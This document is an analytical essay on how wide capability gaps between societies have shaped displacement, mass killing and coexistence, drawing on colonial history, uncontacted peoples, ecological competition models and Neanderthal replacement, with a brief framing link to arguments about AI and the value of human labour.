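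Colonists also preferred imported workers because local people who escaped could find help among relatives and neighbours, while someone brought across an ocean had nowhere nearby to go. Settlers sometimes relied on local labour for a long time, as the Australian cattle industry did on Aboriginal workers, but that gave the workers some protection only as long as nobody cheaper or easier to control was available.

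So the stronger party's independence is the share of its output that it could produce without the weaker party, including what it could produce with substitutes for them. For most of history, those substitutes were other people. Machines can be substitutes too, which is why the value of human labour matters so much in arguments about AI.

### Where the capability gap comes in

A wider capability gap affects every factor in the victor's decision. It makes removal easier, because the victor is better able to find people and loses fewer of its own. It also reduces the threat of revolt, which weakens one of the reasons for removal.

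The research that Esteban and colleagues review supports both effects. Governments commit almost all mass killings, and rebels kill more civilians when they are militarily strong or have just won a battle. This suggests that many groups refrain from killing because they lack the means. But mass killing is also more likely when guerrillas are strong and have popular support, which suggests that governments kill partly because they feel threatened.

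A victor with better machines may have no use for the labour of people who know only older methods, but new technology can also make forced labour more valuable. After 1793 the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, made cotton far more profitable in the American South, so planters wanted more enslaved workers to grow it.

The land term can also change, because a group with better technology may find uses for land it once had no reason to take. The table puts the four terms together, using invented values per person removed.

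| Invented case | Land and resources freed | Threat ended | Labour lost | Cost of removal | Victor's net gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Large gap, labour still needed | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Large gap, labour no longer needed | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +3 |
| Large gap, neither labour nor land wanted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

When the gap is small, the lost labour and the difficulty of removal together outweigh what the victor would gain. When the gap is large, removal is much easier, and the outcome depends on whether the victor wants the labour or the land. In the last row, the weaker group survives because nobody wants what it has, but a modest rise in the value of its land would be enough to change that.

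With the invented values, a wider gap reduces the difficulty of removal more than it reduces the threat. If it reduced the threat more, a wider gap could make the weaker group safer even when its labour was useless. The theory does not determine which falls more, and the studies of mass killing mostly compare groups within modern states, where the gap is rarely as wide as it was in Tasmania.

### Ideology and fear

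Victors don't always weigh costs and benefits like this. Over two days in November 1943, German forces shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district of occupied Poland. Most were forced labourers, and Germany badly needed workers. Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the killings after prisoners revolted at the death camps of Treblinka and Sobibor. Fear of more revolts affected the timing, but the Nazis had set out to kill all Jews, including those whose work was useful to them.

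Esteban and colleagues ask whether strategic calculation can explain decisions to exterminate an opponent, however the killers justified them. They don't deny that hatred, revenge and hurt pride play a part. They cite the sociologist Michael Mann, who argued in 2005 that understanding ethnic cleansing takes "a sociology of power" more than a special psychology of the perpetrators. Mann claimed that all cases involve material interests, usually because one group comes to believe it has a collective economic interest against another.

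Material gain is too easy an explanation if it rests only on what the killers believed, because almost any massacre looks rational if we assume they expected to gain enough. The evidence on oil and diamonds is stronger because hatred doesn't determine where those lie. If mass killing is more common where they are plentiful, material interest must explain some of it. But it isn't a sufficient cause, since many countries with oil have never had a mass killing. People may see a group as an enemy because of their ideology, then decide whether to attack it based on the resources they could gain.

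A victor's fear is partly a material consideration, because the defeated may revolt and can't credibly promise not to. Esteban and colleagues open their 2010 paper with Thomas Jefferson's threat that, if forced into war with any tribe, the United States would not stop until it had exterminated that tribe or driven it across the Mississippi. Removing a people for good is one way to avoid having to trust them. But fear doesn't have to match the danger. The prisoners shot in 1943 had almost no means of harming Germany, so even a very wide capability gap may not reassure a victor who has already decided that the defeated are dangerous.

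Beliefs can also protect people. In 1542 the Spanish king banned the enslavement of Indigenous people in the Americas, after years of lobbying by churchmen such as Bartolomé de las Casas. Colonists who wanted the labour opposed the ban and often evaded it, and those in Peru rebelled against the reforms that came with it. The ban also served the king's own interests, since he wanted Indigenous subjects to pay him tribute and did not want the colonists to become too powerful.

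## Where populations were replaced and where they were not

Peoples who faced equally wide capability gaps fared very differently, and some were nearly destroyed by neighbours who were only slightly more capable. We would expect both if the winner's aims decide what happens to the losers. The table gives the usual rough estimates of population. Those from before the first census could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

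| People | Winner's lead | What the winner mostly wanted | Population before | Population later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Very wide | Land | 3,000–10,000 (1803) | 47 in the government settlement (1847) |
| Aboriginal people, all of Australia | Very wide | Land | 300,000–1 million (1788) | About 100,000 (1900) |
| Native peoples of the US and Canada | Wide | Land | 2–7 million or more (1500) | About 400,000 (1900) |
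| People of India | Wide by 1850 | Revenue and trade | About 180 million (1750) | About 390 million (1941) |
| Herero of Namibia | Wide | Land and cattle | About 80,000 (1904) | About 15,000 (1911) |
| Moriori of the Chatham Islands | Narrow, apart from guns | Somewhere to live | About 1,700 (1835) | 101 (1862) |
| Māori in the Musket Wars | A few years' access to guns | Revenge, captives, land | About 100,000 (1810s) | 70,000–80,000 (1840) |
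| People of central Mexico | Wide | Tribute and labour | 5–25 million (1519) | About 1 million (early 1600s) |

### Australia and North America

In Tasmania, the number of colonists rose from about 2,000 in 1817 to 12,600 in 1824, and by then they had put some 200,000 sheep on the island's open hunting grounds. They had convict labour, so they had little use for Aboriginal workers. In the war that followed, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive out the Aboriginal people who remained, but the men captured just two. The war ended after George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, persuaded the survivors to leave, apparently by promising that they could come back.

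Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, though many writers have called them extinct. Most Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women whom sealers took, often by force, to the islands north of Tasmania. About 30,000 people in the state identified as Indigenous in the 2021 census.

On the Australian mainland, smallpox broke out around Sydney in 1789, little more than a year after the first convicts landed, and may have killed half the Aboriginal people in that area. Between 1788 and 1928, settlers, soldiers and police killed at least 10,000 Aboriginal people across the continent, and perhaps several times that number. Hunger and further epidemics killed many more.

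Outcomes differed across Australia, although the colonists had much the same advantage everywhere. They took nearly all the good farmland in the south-east. Much of the north and centre was too dry or too remote for dense settlement, and many Aboriginal communities there stayed on their own land. Aboriginal people are now about 30% of the Northern Territory's population and own about half of its land, largely because of a 1976 law.

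Narrowing the capability gap did not protect the Cherokee of the south-eastern United States from displacement. By the late 1820s they had commercial farms, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language. Settlers in Georgia wanted their land, especially after prospectors found gold there. In 1838 the US army forced out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. The Cherokee had become much more like their neighbours in capability, but the United States still had far more total power.

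In California, the same Native peoples faced two waves of colonists with different aims. Spanish missionaries arrived in 1769 and made Native people work on mission farms. The Native population fell from about 310,000 to 150,000 by the late 1840s, mainly because of disease. Then the gold rush brought hundreds of thousands of people who wanted the land, and by 1870 only about 30,000 Native Californians were left. The population fell by about 1% a year before the gold rush and about 7% a year once it began.

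The change in aims may not be the only reason for that, since the missions controlled only part of the coast and far more newcomers arrived after 1848 than before. Settlers and soldiers killed somewhere between 9,500 and 16,000 Native Californians during the gold rush and the decades after it, about a tenth of the total population loss. Disease, hunger and forced labour accounted for most of the rest.

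### India and Africa

In 1921 there were roughly 160,000 British people in India, about one for every 2,000 Indians. The British took over a working system of land taxes and had no plan to farm the country themselves. Their rule could still be deadly. More than five million people died in the famine of 1876–78, and about three million in Bengal in 1943. Each famine killed several times as many people as lived in Australia in 1788, but neither led to replacement, because nobody else moved onto the land.

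European states held about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths in 1914. They had machine guns, steamships and quinine, so the capability gap was at least as wide as the one between the British and the Cherokee. But Africans remained the great majority almost everywhere, and the continent's population more than doubled between 1900 and 1960.

Germany fought large revolts in two of its African colonies at almost the same time. In German East Africa, now mostly Tanzania, people armed with spears and a few old guns rebelled in 1905 against being forced to grow cotton. German troops burned villages and crops, and between 75,000 and 300,000 people died, most of them from hunger. Germany continued to rule the survivors, who grew crops for export.

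In German South West Africa, now Namibia, settlers wanted the pasture and cattle of the Herero, who revolted in 1904. The Herero had many modern rifles. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert and ordered his men to shoot any who returned. The governor objected that the colony needed the Herero as cattle breeders and labourers, but Trotha was in command. Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, and the army put the survivors in camps, where many more died. About four fifths of the Herero were dead by 1911, and the government had confiscated almost all their land. Their descendants are still a substantial minority in Namibia.

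The better-armed people fared worse, so the size of the capability gap can't explain why the outcomes differed. The settlers' demand for land explains part of the difference. The rest seems to depend on who made the decisions, since the governor and the general disagreed about the same people at the same time.

### The Musket Wars and the Moriori

Māori tribes had fought one another for centuries with clubs and spears. The northern tribes were the first to trade regularly with European ships, and one of their leaders, Hongi Hika, returned from England and Sydney in 1821 with several hundred muskets. His people used them to attack tribes that had almost none. They also took captives, who grew potatoes and prepared flax that the captors traded for more muskets, so their small early lead grew.

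Perhaps 20,000 people died between about 1810 and 1840, many of them from hunger and disease. Raids left the area around present-day Auckland empty for more than a decade. By the mid-1830s nearly every tribe had guns, attacks had become much riskier, and the fighting declined.

Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, two of the tribes that other Māori had driven from their homes, heard that the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres to the east, had plenty of food and people who did not fight. In 1835 about 900 of them seized a European ship and went there. The Moriori who lived on the islands descended from the same Polynesian settlers as the Māori, but had lived apart for several hundred years under a law against killing. They outnumbered the newcomers by almost two to one. Their elders debated whether to resist and decided to keep the law.

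The invaders killed roughly 300 Moriori, enslaved the rest, and forbade them to marry or have children with one another. By 1862 there were 101 left. Disease killed many, and Moriori said that others had died of despair. A court later awarded more than 97% of the islands to Māori owners. Tommy Solomon, who died in 1933 and is often called the last Moriori, was the last with no known Māori or European ancestry. About 1,000 people identified as Moriori in 2018.

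A narrow capability gap between societies can produce a completely one-sided conflict. In Hirshleifer's ratio form of the contest success function, a group that does not resist loses everything to any opponent, so the Moriori decision not to resist mattered more than the number of guns. The Māori who invaded the Chatham Islands also had no safe home to return to and wanted the islands for themselves, so they were likely to remove the Moriori whatever the size of the gap.

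But one difference between the two cases does support the usual view of capability gaps. Most Māori tribes could close a gap of a few years by buying guns, and they survived, while the Moriori had no time to catch up.

### Mexico, the Andes and disease

The losses in Mexico and the Andes were among the largest in history, although the Spaniards had strong reasons to keep people alive. By one widely used estimate, the population of what is now Peru fell from about 9 million in 1520 to 600,000 in 1620. The survivors paid tribute, and from the 1570s the Spanish government sent more than 13,000 Andean men a year to the silver mines of Potosí. The government let many communities keep their own land and councils because it needed them to go on supplying workers.

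Epidemics caused most of the deaths. In Mexico, the worst epidemics after the smallpox of 1520 came in 1545 and 1576, when the Spaniards had already ruled for a generation. This timing makes it hard to say how far conquest was to blame. Forced labour, crowded new settlements and hunger make people less likely to survive an infection. Deaths can also rise when most adults in a community fall ill at once, because there may be nobody to fetch water or bring in the harvest.

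Three comparisons help to separate the two causes.

- On the coast of New England, an epidemic killed most of the people in 1616–19, before any lasting English colony existed there. Disease needed only contact with passing ships.
- Hawaii remained an independent kingdom until 1893. Its Native population nevertheless fell from at least 200,000 when the first Europeans arrived in 1778 to about 40,000 in 1890.
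- In Peru, the people of the warm coast died out in many valleys, while those of the cold highlands survived in much larger numbers. The Spaniards ruled both, so climate and disease probably explain much of the difference, although fighting and the loss of irrigation also hurt the coast.

More recent evidence comes from the Amazon, where Brazil's government sent expeditions to make peaceful contact with isolated peoples for much of the twentieth century. According to the anthropologist Priscilla Oliveira, quoted in Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?*, half of a people commonly died within the first year of contact, even when the expeditions took doctors and medicine. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), published by Survival International, the campaign group Oliveira works for, estimates that disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly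 contacted people.

Some contacts were less deadly. Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados* reports that a quarter of the Zo'é of northern Brazil died of ordinary illnesses such as flu after evangelical missionaries approached them between 1982 and 1987. The mission disputes this account.

Disease alone can kill most of a population, even if nobody intends harm. Whether the loss is permanent depends on what happens next. Census records show that some Indigenous populations in Brazil fell by up to 99%, but many of them then grew quickly. After an 80% fall, a population regains its old size in about 54 years if it grows by 3% a year, or about 162 years if it grows by 1%.

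Replacement happens when other people occupy the land before the survivors can recover. In Mexico, few outsiders came, and the Indigenous population was growing again by the late seventeenth century. In New England, an epidemic emptied fields, and colonists were already moving onto them in the 1620s. Their settlement made the population loss permanent, so the effects of disease and conquest can't be fully separated there.

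### The global pattern

The economists Louis Putterman and David Weil estimated where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. They summarise the results on VoxEU in *Post Columbian population movements and roots world inequality*.

| Region | Share of today's ancestry from people who lived there in 1500 |
|---|---|
| Caribbean | 0% |
| US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 3% |
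| South America | 20% |
| Mexico and Central America | 65% |
| North Africa, West and Central Asia | 89% |
| Europe | 94% |
| South, Southeast and East Asia | 94–98% |

For India alone the figure is 97.9%. Using the same data, Ertan and colleagues note that about 10% of the world's people live in countries where the large majority of ancestors came from another part of the world, and 80% live in countries where at least nine tenths of the ancestry is local. In 11.5% of countries, less than a tenth of the ancestry is local. The countries where large-scale replacement has occurred since 1500 therefore hold a small share of the world's people, but they cover a large share of its land.

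These figures have two weaknesses as a measure of displacement. Putterman and Weil worked largely from encyclopaedias and had to infer people's origins from ethnic labels, so the figures can miss small shares. Genetic studies, for example, find some Indigenous ancestry in Puerto Rico and other Caribbean islands. A low share also doesn't show that anyone removed the original population, because immigration alone can make a people a small minority. A Native population that stayed constant at 5 million would still have been less than 2% of the United States population in 2000.

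Economists have also collected the European share of each colony's population from colonial records to study what predicted European settlement. The average share was only 7%, and very few colonies were above 12.5%. Three factors explained most of the variation. Europeans made up a smaller share where the local population had been dense before they came, and a larger share further from the equator and where European diseases had killed most of the inhabitants.

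All three conditions favoured settlers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Southern Africa had a mild climate and few people, but its inhabitants already had some immunity, and Europeans remained a minority. Most of tropical Africa and Asia lacked at least two of the conditions.

The death toll from disease hardly varied within each region in these data, so the measure only shows whether a country is in the Americas or Oceania. It therefore can't separate the effect of disease from the effects of anything else those regions had in common, including their long isolation and their lack of steel.

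No published study appears to test whether technology in 1500 still predicts replacement after controlling for population density and disease. Ertan and colleagues come closest. They used early development, geography, malaria and the date of colonisation to predict what share of a country's present population has European ancestry. Places that Europeans colonised earlier ended up with a larger share. However, their regression leaves out population density and deaths from smallpox.

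One result from the study of colonial records suggests that population density affected replacement more directly than the capability gap did. An index of the wild plants and animals available for farming about 12,000 years ago helps to predict population density in 1500, but it didn't predict European settlement once the model included density. If the same is true of technology, the gap influenced replacement mainly by determining how many people already lived on the land.

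Even a proper test would be hard to interpret. Better technology supports denser populations, so holding density constant removes part of the effect being tested. Peoples who lacked steel in 1500 had often never been exposed to smallpox either, since isolation had kept out both. Africa offers the best chance to separate the effects of technology and disease. Many African societies were far behind Europe technologically by the nineteenth century but had long shared its diseases, and Europeans conquered most of them without replacing them. This suggests that disease and density better explain replacement, although Africa's own diseases also discouraged settlers.

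### Peoples who avoid contact

The widest capability gaps today are between modern states and small groups who refuse contact with outsiders and live by hunting, gathering and some farming. Survival International counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries, about 95% of them in the Amazon and 124 in Brazil. Some have only a few dozen members. Most are aware of the outside world, and many avoid it because outsiders attacked their parents or grandparents.

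These groups have no means of deterring a state and pay it no taxes. Many survive because the forest around them was hard to reach and, in some countries, because the government forbids contact. Brazil adopted that rule in 1987, after officials who had led expeditions to contact such groups concluded that contact brought disaster however careful they were. One of them, Sydney Possuelo, had taken part in first contacts with seven peoples and reported deaths and loss of land in every case. Government teams now watch for traces of the groups, such as abandoned camps, and try to keep intruders out.

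The rule doesn't protect everyone equally. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, has 114 records of isolated groups in the Amazon. It has confirmed 29 and is studying 25. The other 60 are based on less certain information, such as a few sightings. In O Povo's *Brasil lidera número de povos isolados, mas há lacunas na proteção* (2025), the anthropologist Fábio Ribeiro says that a group gets protection only when Funai can prove that it exists. A Funai official replies that many unconfirmed groups already live inside protected areas.

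Even a confirmed group can wait decades for its land to be marked out. In 1999 Funai confirmed that the Kawahiva exist, but it did not begin marking the boundaries of their 411,000 hectares on the ground until 2026, according to Brasil 247's *Funai inicia demarcação de terra Kawahiva após espera de quase 30 anos*.

The main danger is that outsiders now want what is on the groups' land. Survival International finds that logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40%, drug gangs more than 30% and agribusiness more than 20%. O Povo reports that applications to mine rare earths and other critical minerals surround 80% of the 55 Brazilian groups that Funai has confirmed or is studying. The Funai official expects the pressure to grow sharply because these are the last places with untouched resources.

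Survival International, which campaigns for uncontacted peoples, warns that almost half of all uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years if nothing changes. This forecast is hard to check. Daniel Aristizabal, who heads the secretariat of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he lacked the information to endorse the forecast, but he agreed that the situation was at a tipping point (*Report urges full protection of world’s 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples*, 2025).

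In November 2026 a group of Awá, who live in isolation in the Brazilian state of Maranhão, came out of the forest, accepted food from a neighbouring people and then went back. *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026) counts about 20 people, and dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026) counts 15. Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples said the approach could have been a cry for help, since illegal loggers and miners may be hemming the group in. The government first instructed its staff not to force contact, because even flu could kill the Awá.

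India similarly protects the people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, by banning outsiders from coming within five kilometres. The islanders have also defended themselves, and in 2018 they shot dead an American missionary who had landed illegally. They may have avoided the fate of their neighbours, the Great Andamanese peoples, whose numbers fell by as much as 99% after the British built a prison colony on the main Andaman islands in 1858. Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* takes that figure from Survival International.

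Nobody knows how many Sentinelese there are. The government estimates 50, while Boursorama's *Inde* gives a range of 50 to 150. Daily Thanthi's *சென்டினல் தீவில் மக்களை எப்படி கணக்கெடுப்பது?* gives official counts of 117 in 1911, 39 in 2001 and 15 in 2011, but recent census teams counted only the people they could see from a distance. For the 2027 census, officials are considering drones, satellites and heat-sensing cameras.

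Some experts think isolation can't last. Two American anthropologists argued in *Science* in 2015 that governments should contact all isolated peoples. Anstice Justin, an Indian anthropologist who visited North Sentinel on official missions between 1986 and 2004, now favours organised contact to protect the islanders from fishermen and thrill-seekers. One thrill-seeker landed in 2025 to make a video. But in Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), the researcher Manish Chandi counts misinformed welfare policies among the threats to India's island tribes, alongside illegal fishing and large building projects.

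The survival of 196 groups is weak evidence that a very wide capability gap is safe for the weaker side, because the groups that did not survive are much harder to count. In 1995 Funai agents contacted the Akuntsu, in western Brazil. According to Survival International's *Uncontacted Peoples*, ranchers had massacred almost all of them and bulldozed their houses to hide the killings. No outsider speaks their language, so the details may never be known. Survival International also describes a man who lived alone elsewhere in the Brazilian Amazon for 26 years after attackers killed everyone else in his tribe. When he died, nobody knew his name or what his people had called themselves.

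Suppose (with invented numbers) that 300 small groups once faced a far stronger society, and 100 were destroyed. If we know about all 200 survivors but only 20 of the destroyed groups, we would calculate that 9% were destroyed, when the true figure is 33%. The same problem affects older history, because many peoples died out before anyone who could write had met them.

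## How one population replaces another without war

A group can lose its land to neighbours who never attack it if those neighbours use up the resources it lives on. The chance of total displacement without fighting (*q* in the earlier formula) therefore depends partly on how much the two groups need the same resources.

Ecologists have a standard model of how one population replaces another. Volterra, Lotka and Gause laid its foundations between the mid-1920s and the mid-1930s, according to *Resource competition and technological diversity*.

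### When the weaker group dies out

Let *N*₁ be the size of the stronger group and *N*₂ the size of the weaker one. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations give the rate at which each group grows or shrinks:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ × [1 − (*N*₁ + *b*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁]

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ × [1 − (*N*₂ + *b*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂]

- *r* is how fast a group grows when it has plenty of room.
- *K* is its carrying capacity, the number of its members that the land could support if the other group were absent.
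- *b*₂₁ is the overlap, or how much room one member of the stronger group takes from the weaker group, compared with one of the weaker group's own members. At 0 the groups don't affect each other, and at 1 they need exactly the same things. (*b*₁₂ is the same effect in the other direction.)

Better tools or farming methods let the same land feed more people, so the equations represent a capability gap mainly as a difference between the two groups' carrying capacities, *K*₁ and *K*₂.

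Suppose the stronger group has filled the land, so that *N*₁ equals *K*₁, and only a few members of the weaker group remain. With *N*₂ close to zero, the second equation becomes

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ × [1 − *b*₂₁*K*₁/*K*₂]

The weaker group shrinks when the bracket is negative, which happens when *b*₂₁ is greater than *K*₂/*K*₁.

If the land can support either 800 members of the weaker group or 1,000 of the stronger (invented numbers), the threshold is 0.8, so both groups survive at an overlap of 0.7. If the stronger group's capacity rises to 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.08, and the weaker group dies out at the same overlap. Ecologists call this outcome competitive exclusion.

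The table shows where the weaker group's numbers settle, assuming that the overlap is the same in both directions.

| Stronger group's capacity | Overlap | Threshold | Weaker group's final size (800 if alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 196 |
| 1,100 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 59 |
| 1,200 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 700 |

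A group can lose most of what it had without crossing the threshold for total displacement. In the first row, the group survives with a quarter of its numbers. In the second, only a remnant is left, which counts as total displacement.

A wider gap also speeds up the decline. If the weaker group would grow by 1% a year with plenty of room, then once few of its members remain, their number halves about every 1,400 years when the stronger group's capacity is 1,200, and about every nine years when that capacity is 10,000.

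The weaker group can survive a wider gap if the stronger group gets its extra capacity from things the weaker group doesn't use. The weaker group is displaced if the overlap multiplied by the stronger group's capacity exceeds the weaker group's own capacity. When the stronger group's capacity rises tenfold and the overlap falls tenfold, from 0.7 to 0.07, that product stays the same, so the weaker group still survives.

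*Synthetic Ecosystems* describes another way, besides exclusion, for one group to disappear. If each group limits the other more than it limits itself, whichever has a large enough head start in numbers drives out the other, so even the less capable group can win.

The first farmers in central Europe lived near hunter-gatherers for a long time. To reproduce this, *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* needed an overlap of only about 0.2 and three to seven times as many farmers as hunter-gatherers. If the population ratios are close to the ratios of carrying capacity, the threshold overlap between survival and extinction was between 0.14 and 0.33. The hunter-gatherers would have been near that threshold, where any decline would be slow.

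People can also join the other group or copy its methods, which animals mostly can't do. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* therefore fits a version of the model that includes cultural assimilation, as well as growth and competition, to three archaeological cases. When a hunter-gatherer takes up farming, one population shrinks and the other grows without anyone dying.

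The equations don't distinguish between peaceful and violent competition. A group shrinks whether its neighbours kill its members or eat the deer they would have hunted, and a measured overlap may include both effects. The model shows that one population can replace another without war, but a good fit to the evidence doesn't rule out that war occurred.

### Culture and the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival about 45,000 years ago. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) found in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* that the two used similar environments and resources. This suggests a large overlap in their niches, so even a modest difference in carrying capacity could have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals without war.

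*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) assumes that the largest population a group can sustain depends on its level of culture, which could mean the size or sophistication of its toolkit. A larger population produces more inventions, and better tools support a larger population. Each group can therefore settle into one of two stable states, either large with a high level of culture or small with a low one. Neanderthals and modern humans could have ended up in different states because of their histories, even if they were equally intelligent.

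*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version of the model that counts skilled people instead of measuring a level of culture. In its main example, an area supports 20 people at the low skill level and 50 at the high one, in arbitrary units. If Neanderthals are at the low level and modern humans at the high one, the threshold overlap is 20/50, or 0.4. Neanderthals die out at an overlap of 0.5. At 0.1, about 15 Neanderthals survive alongside 48 modern humans, and Wakano and colleagues expect interbreeding to gradually absorb the Neanderthals.

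A small group can displace a larger one in this model, but only if it has enough skilled people. With the parameter values Wakano and colleagues use, a group needs at least 11 skilled members to have the high capacity.

Suppose 12 skilled modern humans reach an area with 20 Neanderthals, and the overlap is 0.5, so each member of one group takes up half a place for the other. The modern humans have 50 places, of which 22 are filled, so they can keep growing. The Neanderthals have only 20 places but the two groups together need 26 of them, so the Neanderthals decline until none are left. If only ten modern humans arrive, they are one short of the threshold for the higher capacity, so they also have 20 places, and the two groups settle at about 13 each.

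The 12 newcomers must also grow in number before they lose their skills, since people forget them and children don't always learn them. Gilpin and colleagues found that a small group is more likely to succeed when population changes faster than culture does.

In Wakano and colleagues' model of both species spreading across a landscape, modern humans advanced in two waves. A sparse first wave lived among the Neanderthals, and a denser one later replaced them. But if maintaining the high carrying capacity required too many skilled people, the second wave retreated, and both species ended up living everywhere at low density.

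The model shows that a cultural lead could have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals, but it assumes that they had one. Wakano and colleagues start every modern human population at the high cultural level and every Neanderthal population at the low one, and admit that this may be special pleading. Some archaeologists see no substantial difference between the two species' technology and think modern humans were simply more numerous.

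### Replacement with no advantage

*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) presents a model in which neither Neanderthals nor modern humans have any advantage. The model divides Europe into a fixed number of territories, each with one band. At every step, a random band dies out and a copy of another band takes its place. Occasionally the replacement is a band of modern humans from Africa.

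The number of Neanderthal bands rises and falls by chance. If modern humans disappear from Europe, more can arrive from Africa, but if the Neanderthals disappear, they are extinct. As long as migration continues in one direction, modern humans are certain to replace them eventually, even if neither group has an advantage.

If bands can move both ways at equal rates, the odds in favour of the more numerous species are roughly the square of the ratio between the two home populations. A species with twice the numbers is therefore about four times as likely as the other to be the survivor.

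Kolodny and Feldman also asked whether chance could have replaced the Neanderthals quickly enough. They assumed that the two species overlapped for 12,000 years and that Europe supported 5,000 people in bands of 50. The evidence would then rule out their model only if territories changed hands less than about once in 500 years. By the same arithmetic, the limit is about once in 200 years if the overlap lasted only 5,000 years. Nobody knows how often Neanderthal territories changed hands, but neither rate seems impossible.

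They offer this as a null hypothesis, the simplest explanation, against which others should be tested. They think that physical and genetic differences between the species very probably mattered. But even if Neanderthals had a small advantage, repeated migration by modern humans would probably still have led to their replacement. The replacement of one population by another is therefore poor evidence that the surviving population was more capable.

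The neutral model also relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that every territory is equally useful to both species and that the number of bands Europe can hold is fixed. But population density in many parts of Europe rose by a factor of two to ten around the time of the replacement or in the next ten thousand years. A higher carrying capacity for modern humans would explain that rise. Kolodny and Feldman reply that the new culture behind such growth may have resulted from the two species meeting, so it can't be assumed to have caused the replacement.

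Other models give different results on whether competition mattered. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) found in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* that Neanderthals might have died out just because there were so few of them. Relatives had children together, low population density itself made it harder to survive and reproduce (an Allee effect), and bad luck could wipe out a small group. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports simulations in which only competition with modern humans explained such a rapid disappearance.

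None of this rules out violence. Feldman, who worked on both the cultural and the neutral models, said in Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) that there was presumably a lot of it, and that a hand axe is also a weapon.

The two species also had children together. People whose ancestors come from outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, which is evidence against a complete extermination. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* explains the whole disappearance by interbreeding, as small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities until little Neanderthal ancestry was left. It puts the Neanderthal population at a tenth to a hundredth of the modern human one. If two populations of those sizes merged, their descendants would have between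 1% and 9% Neanderthal ancestry, a range that includes the actual 2%.

However, an expanding population absorbs local people all along its frontier, so local DNA can build up in it. Using simulations, Currat and Excoffier found that even a little interbreeding there would have left far more Neanderthal DNA than we have today. They concluded that something must have kept the two species from interbreeding freely. Natural selection has also removed some Neanderthal genes since then, so the 2% is only a rough guide to how much they interbred.

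### Ancestry in Britain after 2500 BC

For more recent periods, geneticists can measure replacement directly from DNA in skeletons. In 2018 a team led by Iñigo Olalde studied 400 ancient Europeans and found that migrants from the continent began reaching Britain in about 2450 BC, bringing Bell Beaker pottery. Within a few centuries, about 90% of the ancestry of people in Britain came from these migrants and others like them. The rest came from the earlier farmers, whose communities had built Stonehenge.

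DNA shows whose descendants survived but gives little evidence of how anyone died, so this was not necessarily a massacre. Suppose that newcomers and their descendants made up a tenth of the population at first and nine tenths after 400 years, or about 16 generations. They would have needed about 32% more surviving children per person than the locals in each generation. Better food, more land or less disease could account for that without any killing, and continued migration would reduce the difference needed.

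Disease may have contributed. Researchers have found plague DNA in British skeletons about 4,000 years old, but nobody knows whether plague arrived early enough to help the first migrants.

The replacement may also have been slower than it appears. Many of the earlier farmers cremated their dead, and cremation destroys DNA. Communities that kept cremating their dead after the migrants arrived could have survived for generations without showing up in the genetic record.

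Archaeologists have found little sign of widespread killing in Britain at the time, although cremation would have hidden wounds. The newcomers brought the first metalworking to Britain, so they had some technological lead. The evidence can't show whether that lead, their numbers, disease or violence mattered most.

### Peaceful outcomes in nature

Much of the support for the earlier claim that powerful agents usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference comes from examples in nature, several of which involve a very wide capability gap. The table sorts the examples by how unequal the parties are and how much their needs overlap.

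| Example | Gap | Overlap | What protects the weaker party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian wolves and young gelada monkeys | Modest | Low | Wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys |
| Rival gangs or companies | Small | High | Each can hurt the other |
| Humans and bees | Very wide | Low | Bees pollinate crops |
| Humans and jellyfish | Very wide | Low | Avoiding jellyfish is easier than killing them all |
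| Humans and plankton | Very wide | Low | Humans mostly ignore plankton |

None of these peaceful cases combines a very wide capability gap with a high overlap. Rainforest animals come closest, because farmers and loggers want the land the animals live on. Supporters of the argument accept that these animals have fared badly, although humans were mostly indifferent to them.

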